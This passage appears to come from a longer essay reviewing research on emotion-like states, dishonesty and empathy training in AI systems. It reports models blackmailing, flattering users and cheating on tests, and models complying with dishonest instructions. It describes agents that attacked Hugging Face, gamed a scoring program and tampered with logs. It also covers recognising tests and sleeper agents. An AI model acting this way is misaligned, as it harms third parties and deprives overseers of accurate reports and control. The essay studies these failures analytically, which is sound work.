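The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model. The released version recognised the situation as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. This result is weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the situation was real.

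Some emotions acted as a safeguard, as they do in people. When the researchers weakened "nervous", Claude blackmailed more often and wrote with fewer moral doubts. In one run it called using leverage for good ends "strategic excellence". A little anger also increased blackmail, but a lot made Claude tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage, much as anger can spoil a person's plan.

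Strengthening the emotions "loving", "happy" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. When one user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally suggested that he was remembering the paintings that seemed to come true and forgetting the rest. With "loving" strengthened, it praised his gift and encouraged him to paint happier things. Weakening "loving" made Claude blunter. Batson's participants moved a sick girl ahead of other children because they felt for her, and warmth seems to bias a model's judgement too. A developer who strengthened "calm" to prevent blackmail would also get more flattery.

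People also can't rely on the model's words to notice these states. With "calm" weakened, Claude wrote in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. With "desperate" strengthened, it cheated just as often on the same task, but its reasoning looked methodical and unemotional.

### Why this does not show feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say they do not imply any experience. A novelist needs to understand desperation to write a desperate character, but does not need to feel desperate. The network used the same vectors for the assistant, the user and people in stories. The vectors also tracked whichever emotion mattered for the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting record of how one character felt and found nothing convincing. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Claude's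 vectors may stop representing sadness when the text turns cheerful.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether the stories show that the network has a concept of each emotion. A story about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife can be linked to the word "desperate" without using it, because "arrest" and "lost" often appear near that word in other texts. The paper reproduced much of the evidence with an old, simple technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers and averages the lists. This is a good objection to the evidence from reading the vectors in stories, but it doesn't explain the Tylenol test so easily, because only a number changed in that test. It also doesn't explain why strengthening a vector makes Claude blackmail people.

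In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object to the word "functional". They do not require an emotion to involve a body or conscious feeling, but they expect it to reorganise how a mind works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and makes a person want to escape, and it lasts as long as the danger does. They argue that Claude's vectors change what it writes, but that the network goes through the same fixed steps for each word whatever the emotion.

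They are right that nobody has shown a reorganisation of that kind. But they also say that the vectors do not shift Claude's motivation, which seems inconsistent with the changes in its preferences and in how often it used blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues add that a network can look back at earlier text at any point, so it may not need a lasting state to behave consistently.

The important finding for safety is that a model can learn to behave as desperate people do without anyone giving it a survival instinct. Its training text describes many people who did terrible things when they ran out of options. These experiments can't show whether the model suffers in the process.

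### Carrying out dishonest instructions

In most of these tests, the model misbehaved without being asked, but models may also do wrong when asked. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct either another person or a machine to do a task in which cheating paid. In one task, the person giving the instructions earned more if the agent reported higher die rolls.

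Machines were far more likely than people to carry out completely dishonest instructions, though people did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people. Köbis and colleagues report that a warning forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not stop it. The experiments used models available by 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often.

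One explanation is that the models lacked moral discomfort. A person who reports a six after rolling a two may feel uneasy, or worry about what the researchers will think. A model has no reputation to lose and may feel nothing like unease. The USC group would expect this result.

The other explanation is trained obedience. Developers reward models for doing what users ask, and separately train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons. Misreporting a die roll probably doesn't resemble any of those requests. Trained obedience also explains why models firmly refuse some harmful requests. A lack of discomfort doesn't explain this, because models presumably feel no more about weapons than about dice. Trained obedience also fits the effect of the specific warning, which gives the model a second instruction to obey.

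The two explanations are compatible, since a model could be inclined to obey and also lack the discomfort that might stop it. Adding discomfort would not guarantee that a model refuses, though, because people can obey despite strong discomfort. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, many participants were visibly distressed but kept giving a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to.

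A better test would remove the instruction. Without it, a model that cheats only out of obedience should be honest, while one that lacks scruples should still lie when lying helps it reach its goal. The evidence so far is mixed. Cheung's models were more altruistic than people without being told to be. But Lulla's models told selfish lies about a third of the time before any dark training, and Claude sometimes cheated on impossible programming tasks when it could have reported them as impossible. Obedience is probably the better explanation for the die rolls, but it can't fully explain cheating by models in general.

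### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack as agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI later let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. Two were from METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, was from Redwood Research. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

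According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. METR inferred that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

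The attack on Hugging Face looks more like the single-minded pursuit of a task, combined with indifference to whose computers were affected, than like human malice. In METR's account of the motive, the agents had no wish to hurt Hugging Face, and they seem to have attacked it to get a better score. A sales team that falsifies its figures to hit a target behaves similarly, but its members usually want a bonus or fear for their jobs, while there is no need to assume that the agents wanted anything beyond the score.

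The attempts to alter the logs are troubling because people often associate concealment with guilt or fear, but here an interest in the score was enough to produce it. A machine without human drives may therefore still hide what it is doing if it is capable enough and its task rewards the result. Claude's "desperate" vector also rose as Claude kept failing an impossible test, but Claude is another company's model, and the similarity doesn't show that anything like desperation drove OpenAI's agents.

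METR's conclusion about motive is also less certain than its account of what happened. The investigators had to rely largely on what the agents wrote, which is unreliable evidence when agents tamper with logs. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

At least one agent described what another was doing as malicious and took no part. The others could probably also have recognized that the attack was wrong, since they had presumably learned from much the same human writing, but hundreds of them gave more weight to the score.

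## Experiments that train systems for something like empathy

At least one of the OpenAI agents took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and developers want to know how to make the others refuse too. One idea is to train systems to have something that works like empathy. Researchers have tried this with language models, small game-playing networks and simulated animals.

### Treating Bob like oneself

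In experiments by Meffert and colleagues, psychopathic offenders showed less overlap than other people between the brain's response to their own pain and its response to someone else's. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio tried to increase a similar overlap in language models. They hoped that a model would deceive people less if it processed them more as it processes itself.

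In their main test, the model has to imagine that it is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap item and another an expensive one. In this scenario, the model and Bob both want to steal the expensive item, but only the model knows where it is. Bob asks the model where to find it. If the model points him to the cheap item, the researchers count the answer as deceptive.

The training works like this:

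1. The model reads an unfinished sentence about itself, which says that it intends to steal an item and begins to ask which room it would recommend to itself.
2. It reads the same sentence with Bob in its place.
3. The researchers record the activity in one layer of the network both times, and adjust the network to make the two patterns more alike.

The quantity they reduce is the average squared difference between the patterns,

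L = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where sᵢ and oᵢ are the i-th of n activity values for the sentence about the model itself and the sentence about Bob. If the patterns were (3, 1) and (1, 1), for example, L would be (4 + 0)/2 = 2. It falls to 0 when the layer responds identically to both sentences.

The researchers don't show the model any honest answers. But it would presumably send itself to the expensive item, so if it handles Bob's request the same way, it should send him there too. The table shows how often three models deceived Bob and their scores out of 10 on a test of general ability. The researchers did not train the model on "Escape Room" or "Treasure Hunt", where it can mislead Bob about a key or a treasure.

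| | Mistral (7 billion adjustable numbers) | Gemma (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar test, original model | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar test, original model asked to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar test, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Escape Room, before and after | 98.8%, 59.2% | 98.8%, 6.6% | 100%, 0.5% |
| Treasure Hunt, before and after | 100%, 99.7% | 100%, 0% | 99.6%, 0% |
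| General ability, before and after | 7.26, 7.30 | 8.81, 8.40 | 8.96, 8.50 |

These effects are large for so little training. Carauleanu and colleagues trained all three models, five times each, in about 65 minutes on one graphics processor. The two larger models lost a little general ability.

Mistral may have learned only to answer differently when a prompt resembles the training sentences, since its training hardly affected its performance on Treasure Hunt. The larger models did much better there, so they had learned more than a response to particular words. But the tests are much alike, and a model could pass them by learning only to name the place that holds the valuable item. Having Bob ask for the cheap item instead would test for this shortcut, because an honest model would then send him to the other room rather than still naming the one with the valuable item.

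The researchers also checked that the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. In the test, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma were always right, and CalmeRys was right 95% of the time. This is reassuring about the models' ability to make the distinction, but it also suggests that the overlap may be limited to a narrow kind of question.

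It is also unclear whether the overlap caused the honesty. In Gemma, deception fell by 90 percentage points, but the difference between the two patterns did not change in one kind of layer. The researchers then looked at the attention layers, where the difference had fallen by about 30%. That is consistent with their explanation, but it is weaker evidence because they chose this measure after the first one failed. The amount of deception before training also probably depends heavily on the details of the test. An abstract on the NeurIPS conference website, also titled *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, gives a different starting rate for the same Mistral model, with deception falling from 95.2% to 15.9%.

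Even if the result is genuine, it would show honesty towards Bob, which is different from concern for others. The expensive item presumably belongs to somebody, and a model that empathized with the owner might refuse to tell a burglar where it is.

### Honest because it ignores the other player

Carauleanu and colleagues also tried their method on a simple agent in a game. A blue agent's input shows which of two landmarks is the goal and which is fake. A red agent's input doesn't, so it follows the blue agent and gets trapped if it reaches the fake landmark. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent when the red one was near the fake landmark, and it learned to lead the red agent there before going to the goal.

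They then added the overlap training while continuing to reward deception. They also penalised the agent for moving differently from before, so that it would not forget how to play. Even so, it came to behave much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. This result is more impressive than the burglar test in one way, because the agent still had a reason to deceive.

But the details suggest that the blue agent looks honest because it has learned to react less to the red agent. For the "self" pattern, the researchers used moments when the red agent was out of sight. For the "other" pattern, they changed the blue agent's input so that the red agent appeared nearby. Making these patterns alike teaches the blue agent to respond less to the red agent's presence, so it goes straight to the goal even when followed. A care-home robot trained this way might stop tricking residents,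 but it might also fail to help one who had fallen.

The same problem affects a proposed lie detector. Agents trained to deceive had less overlap than honest ones, and the researchers could tell the two apart 94% of the time from 100 to 500 rounds of play, and every time from longer samples. But an agent that waited for its follower, or guided it around the trap, would also have to react to the follower's presence, so the detector might flag it as a liar. Training a system to score well on overlap would also make a high score weaker evidence of honesty.

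### Mirror neurons in a small network

Monkeys have mirror neurons, which are active both when a monkey does something and when it watches another do the same. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's project at the University of Bath, Wyrick (2025) looked for a similar pattern in small networks. Wyrick hoped that shared signals for one's own distress and another's might give AI an inner reason to cooperate.

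The networks learned a game called Frog and Toad, in which two characters travel over rough ground that drains their energy. A character with no energy is stuck until it catches a fly or the other helps. A character that helps loses one unit of energy, and the other gains two. Neither can leave the other behind, because the game moves on only when both characters move forward.

To measure shared signals, Wyrick compared each neuron's average activity when nobody was in distress with its activity when only Frog was, and when only Toad was. The score for a network with N neurons is

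index = (1/N) Σ min(rise for Frog's distress, rise for Toad's distress).

A neuron's score is the smaller of the two rises, so it scores well only if it responds to both Toad's distress and Frog's. In one network, a neuron's activity rose from about 0.003 to 0.039 when Toad was in distress, and by slightly more when Frog was, so it scored about 0.036. Another neuron responded strongly to Toad's distress but became less active during Frog's, so its score was negative.

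Wyrick tried 50 designs, with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 neurons, and saved more than 3,500 versions during training. Shared signals were clearest in networks that could play reasonably well but were too small to memorise every situation. The signals peaked early in training, then faded as the network made fewer mistakes. This is discouraging if the aim is to put empathy into highly capable systems, because networks that played better apparently relied less on the shared signals. This pattern may not hold for other networks or other games.

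A simpler explanation for the signals is the way the game represents distress. The network's input normally shows Frog as 4 and Toad as 5, but shows either one as 9 when it is in distress. A neuron that responds to nines will therefore respond to both characters' distress. Wyrick made the characters hard to tell apart partly on purpose, since people who don't know which position they will occupy may choose more fairly. But this means the shared signal was partly in the input before the network had learned anything.

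Wyrick traced the connections in a network that chose the labelled action 92% of the time. The neurons that responded to both characters' distress fed most clearly into "leap", which carries Frog past rough ground and saves Frog's energy, rather than into "help". One route to "help" used only neurons that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's. Another used both kinds of neuron, but its strongest input came from one that distinguished the two characters. Similarly, the car seller shares her buyer's unease but relieves it by hurrying him away.

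The network learned to help by imitating a rule, so it did not choose to help in the usual sense. Wyrick wrote the rule, which gave the best action for each situation, including when to help, and trained the network to reproduce its answers on about six million game states. The network would have learned to abandon Toad just as readily if the rule had prescribed that. Wyrick reports having since found similar patterns in transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The small network can show that shared signals sometimes form, but it is poor evidence that they would motivate a system to treat anyone well.

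### Agents that share hunger

A more direct approach makes another's need count in the agent's reward. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, follows their *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). Man also worked with Damasio on machines that have to look after themselves.

Their simplest experiment imitates one in which monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner, who has none. Each agent is either fed or hungry, and a fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step. The game ends if either stays hungry for ten steps in a row. The researchers compared four versions of the agent with the food:

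- The first knew nothing about its partner's hunger and had no stake in it.
- The second could see whether the partner was hungry, which is a simple form of cognitive empathy.
- The third could not see the partner's hunger, but suffered from it through its reward.
- The fourth could see the hunger and also suffered from it.

The first two rarely passed food, and their games ended quickly. The third passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. The fourth could see when the partner was hungry and learned to pass food mainly then, which made its help less wasteful.

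An agent's strain is about 0.05 when it is fed and 3.0 when it is hungry, and the coupled agents added half their partner's strain to their own. Suppose the agent is fed and its partner is hungry. Looking one step ahead, an agent that passes food instead of eating it has a 10% chance of about 2.9 extra units of strain, or 0.29 on average. Passing the food relieves the partner of 2.9 units, half of which count for the agent, so the benefit is about 1.5. The agent should help whenever its partner's strain has a weight above about 0.1. Without coupling, the weight is 0, so helping only adds to the agent's expected strain.

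Yoshida and Man had worked out in advance that an uncoupled agent should always eat, which makes the result less surprising. They also set the weight by hand, so the agents did not discover concern for others on their own. The experiment does clearly show that information about suffering won't make a learner help if nothing in its reward depends on helping.

The same pattern appeared in two other environments. In one, the agent had to fetch food and carry it along a row of five squares. In the other, two agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until it was fed. Coupled agents brought food to a partner that could not move.

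In the hardest version, the agents could not read each other's hunger directly. Each displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its hunger. The agent learned to infer its own hunger from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expressions. On the row of squares, pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent could read its partner's hunger but had no stake in it, and about 2,800 when it could read the hunger and also had a stake in it.

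This worked because the two agents turned hunger into expressions in exactly the same way. A robot has no such advantage with people and could badly misread a resident who smiles because he doesn't want to be a nuisance.

The coupled agents also did better than expected when the part that read expressions had learned nothing, with pairs lasting more than 1,100 steps on average. Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation. Perhaps even a wrong reading gave the agent some reason to deliver food, and because food always does good in the agents' world, clumsy help was much better than none. Real help is rarely so simple, because something meant to relieve a person, such as sleeping pills given to a widower, can also kill him.

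Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, and two colleagues imitated the brain more closely. Their 2022 model, as Wyrick describes it, simulates pain and imitates the human mirror neuron system with a network of cells that send brief pulses, as real neurons do. They applied it to a task in which one agent rescues another. Wyrick calls such models rudimentary, and in a rescue the kind action is again easy to identify.

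### What warmth costs

For most people, an apparently empathic machine will be a chatbot that writes kindly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests the effects of training for that kindness alone.

The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions, which were to acknowledge the user's feelings, offer reassurance and write as if to a trusted friend, while leaving every fact unchanged. The researchers trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions whose answers could be checked.

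| Test | Rise in wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract mentions rises of 10 to 30 points, which can only describe some of the models and conditions. In its summary of the study, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of coughing to prevent a heart attack. Most models say this cannot work, but a warm one may call it "an interesting response" and praise it.

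The gap in error rates between the warm and original models was largest when users said they were sad, growing from about 7.4 to 11.9 percentage points. It shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's stated false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the fifth got worse only on knowledge. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but that explained very little of the difference. Most importantly, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Further training alone was therefore not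 enough to cause the damage, although the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways too. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The models date from 2024, and companies may train newer ones to be warm with less loss of accuracy. People may seldom combine a sad confession with a factual question, but the combination can't be very rare, because people do ask chatbots about illness when they are frightened.

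Researchers disagree about whether warmth also makes models easier to misuse. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models more vulnerable to users who try to get around their safeguards. Both could be right if warm models still refuse blunt requests but give in more easily to clever ones. As a remedy, Cheung and Yang propose giving the model a less agreeable personality during training.

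### Why sounding caring is different from caring

Suppose a widower tells a chatbot that he misses his wife, feels fine, and thinks he can stop taking his heart tablets. A reply that offers sympathy and agrees that he knows his own body best sounds caring. But a friend who wanted him to live would tell him to call his doctor before he missed a dose, and might annoy him by repeating it.

Training can produce warmth without concern for the user's welfare because the warm replies used in training did not depend on how the user was doing a month later. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they write warmly, so a model that learns to write warmly also learns to soften the truth. Raters may make this worse if they prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Researchers found a similar link inside Claude, which became more sycophantic when they strengthened its "loving"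 pattern.

*Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance* (Arman, 2026) adds that the problem may grow during a long conversation. If a chatbot mirrors a user's mood, its reply shapes the user's next message, and small misunderstandings can build up. Arman wants the chatbot to notice and repair misunderstandings while leaving room for disagreement, but the proposed rule for deciding when to do so did no better than simpler rules in two tests.

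Warmth and honesty can go together, as they do in good doctors and therapists. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm disagreement, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. That might well produce a better adviser, but it wouldn't show that the adviser aimed at the widower's good. A model could learn to disagree kindly because training rewarded it, just as it learned to agree kindly.

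The warmth study counts against treating a chatbot's gentle manner as a sign of real concern. It is not evidence against building real concern into a machine, because nobody in the study tried to do that.

### Temptation without witnesses

None of these experiments tests a capable agent that has a strong reason to do harm and little chance of getting caught. The language models in the burglar test had a reason to lie only within the story, and the two larger ones could answer only with the name of a room. Frog had no reason to hurt Toad. Yoshida and Man's agents could neglect a partner to keep themselves fed, but they could not lie, hide what they had done or find a new way to cheat. The warm chatbots only answered questions.

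The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, had time, tools and a score to improve. A system that learned to be honest with Bob about a vase might still do what they did, because to hold back it would first have to recognise the company whose computers it was breaking into as someone who could be harmed.

A better test would give such an agent a task that it could finish only by hurting a third party, with the harm several steps away and apparently unmonitored. The researchers would compare an agent given overlap or coupling training with one given the same amount of other training, and raise the reward for cheating until one of them cheated. They would also have to hide that it was a test, which is difficult with models that recognise tests as often as Claude did. Carauleanu and colleagues want to try their method on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular signal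 triggers hidden bad behaviour.

Small tests can also miss rare misbehaviour. If an agent behaved well in all of 250 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Over a million similar temptations, that rate would lead to up to about 12,000 harmful acts. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to temptations like the ones in the test.
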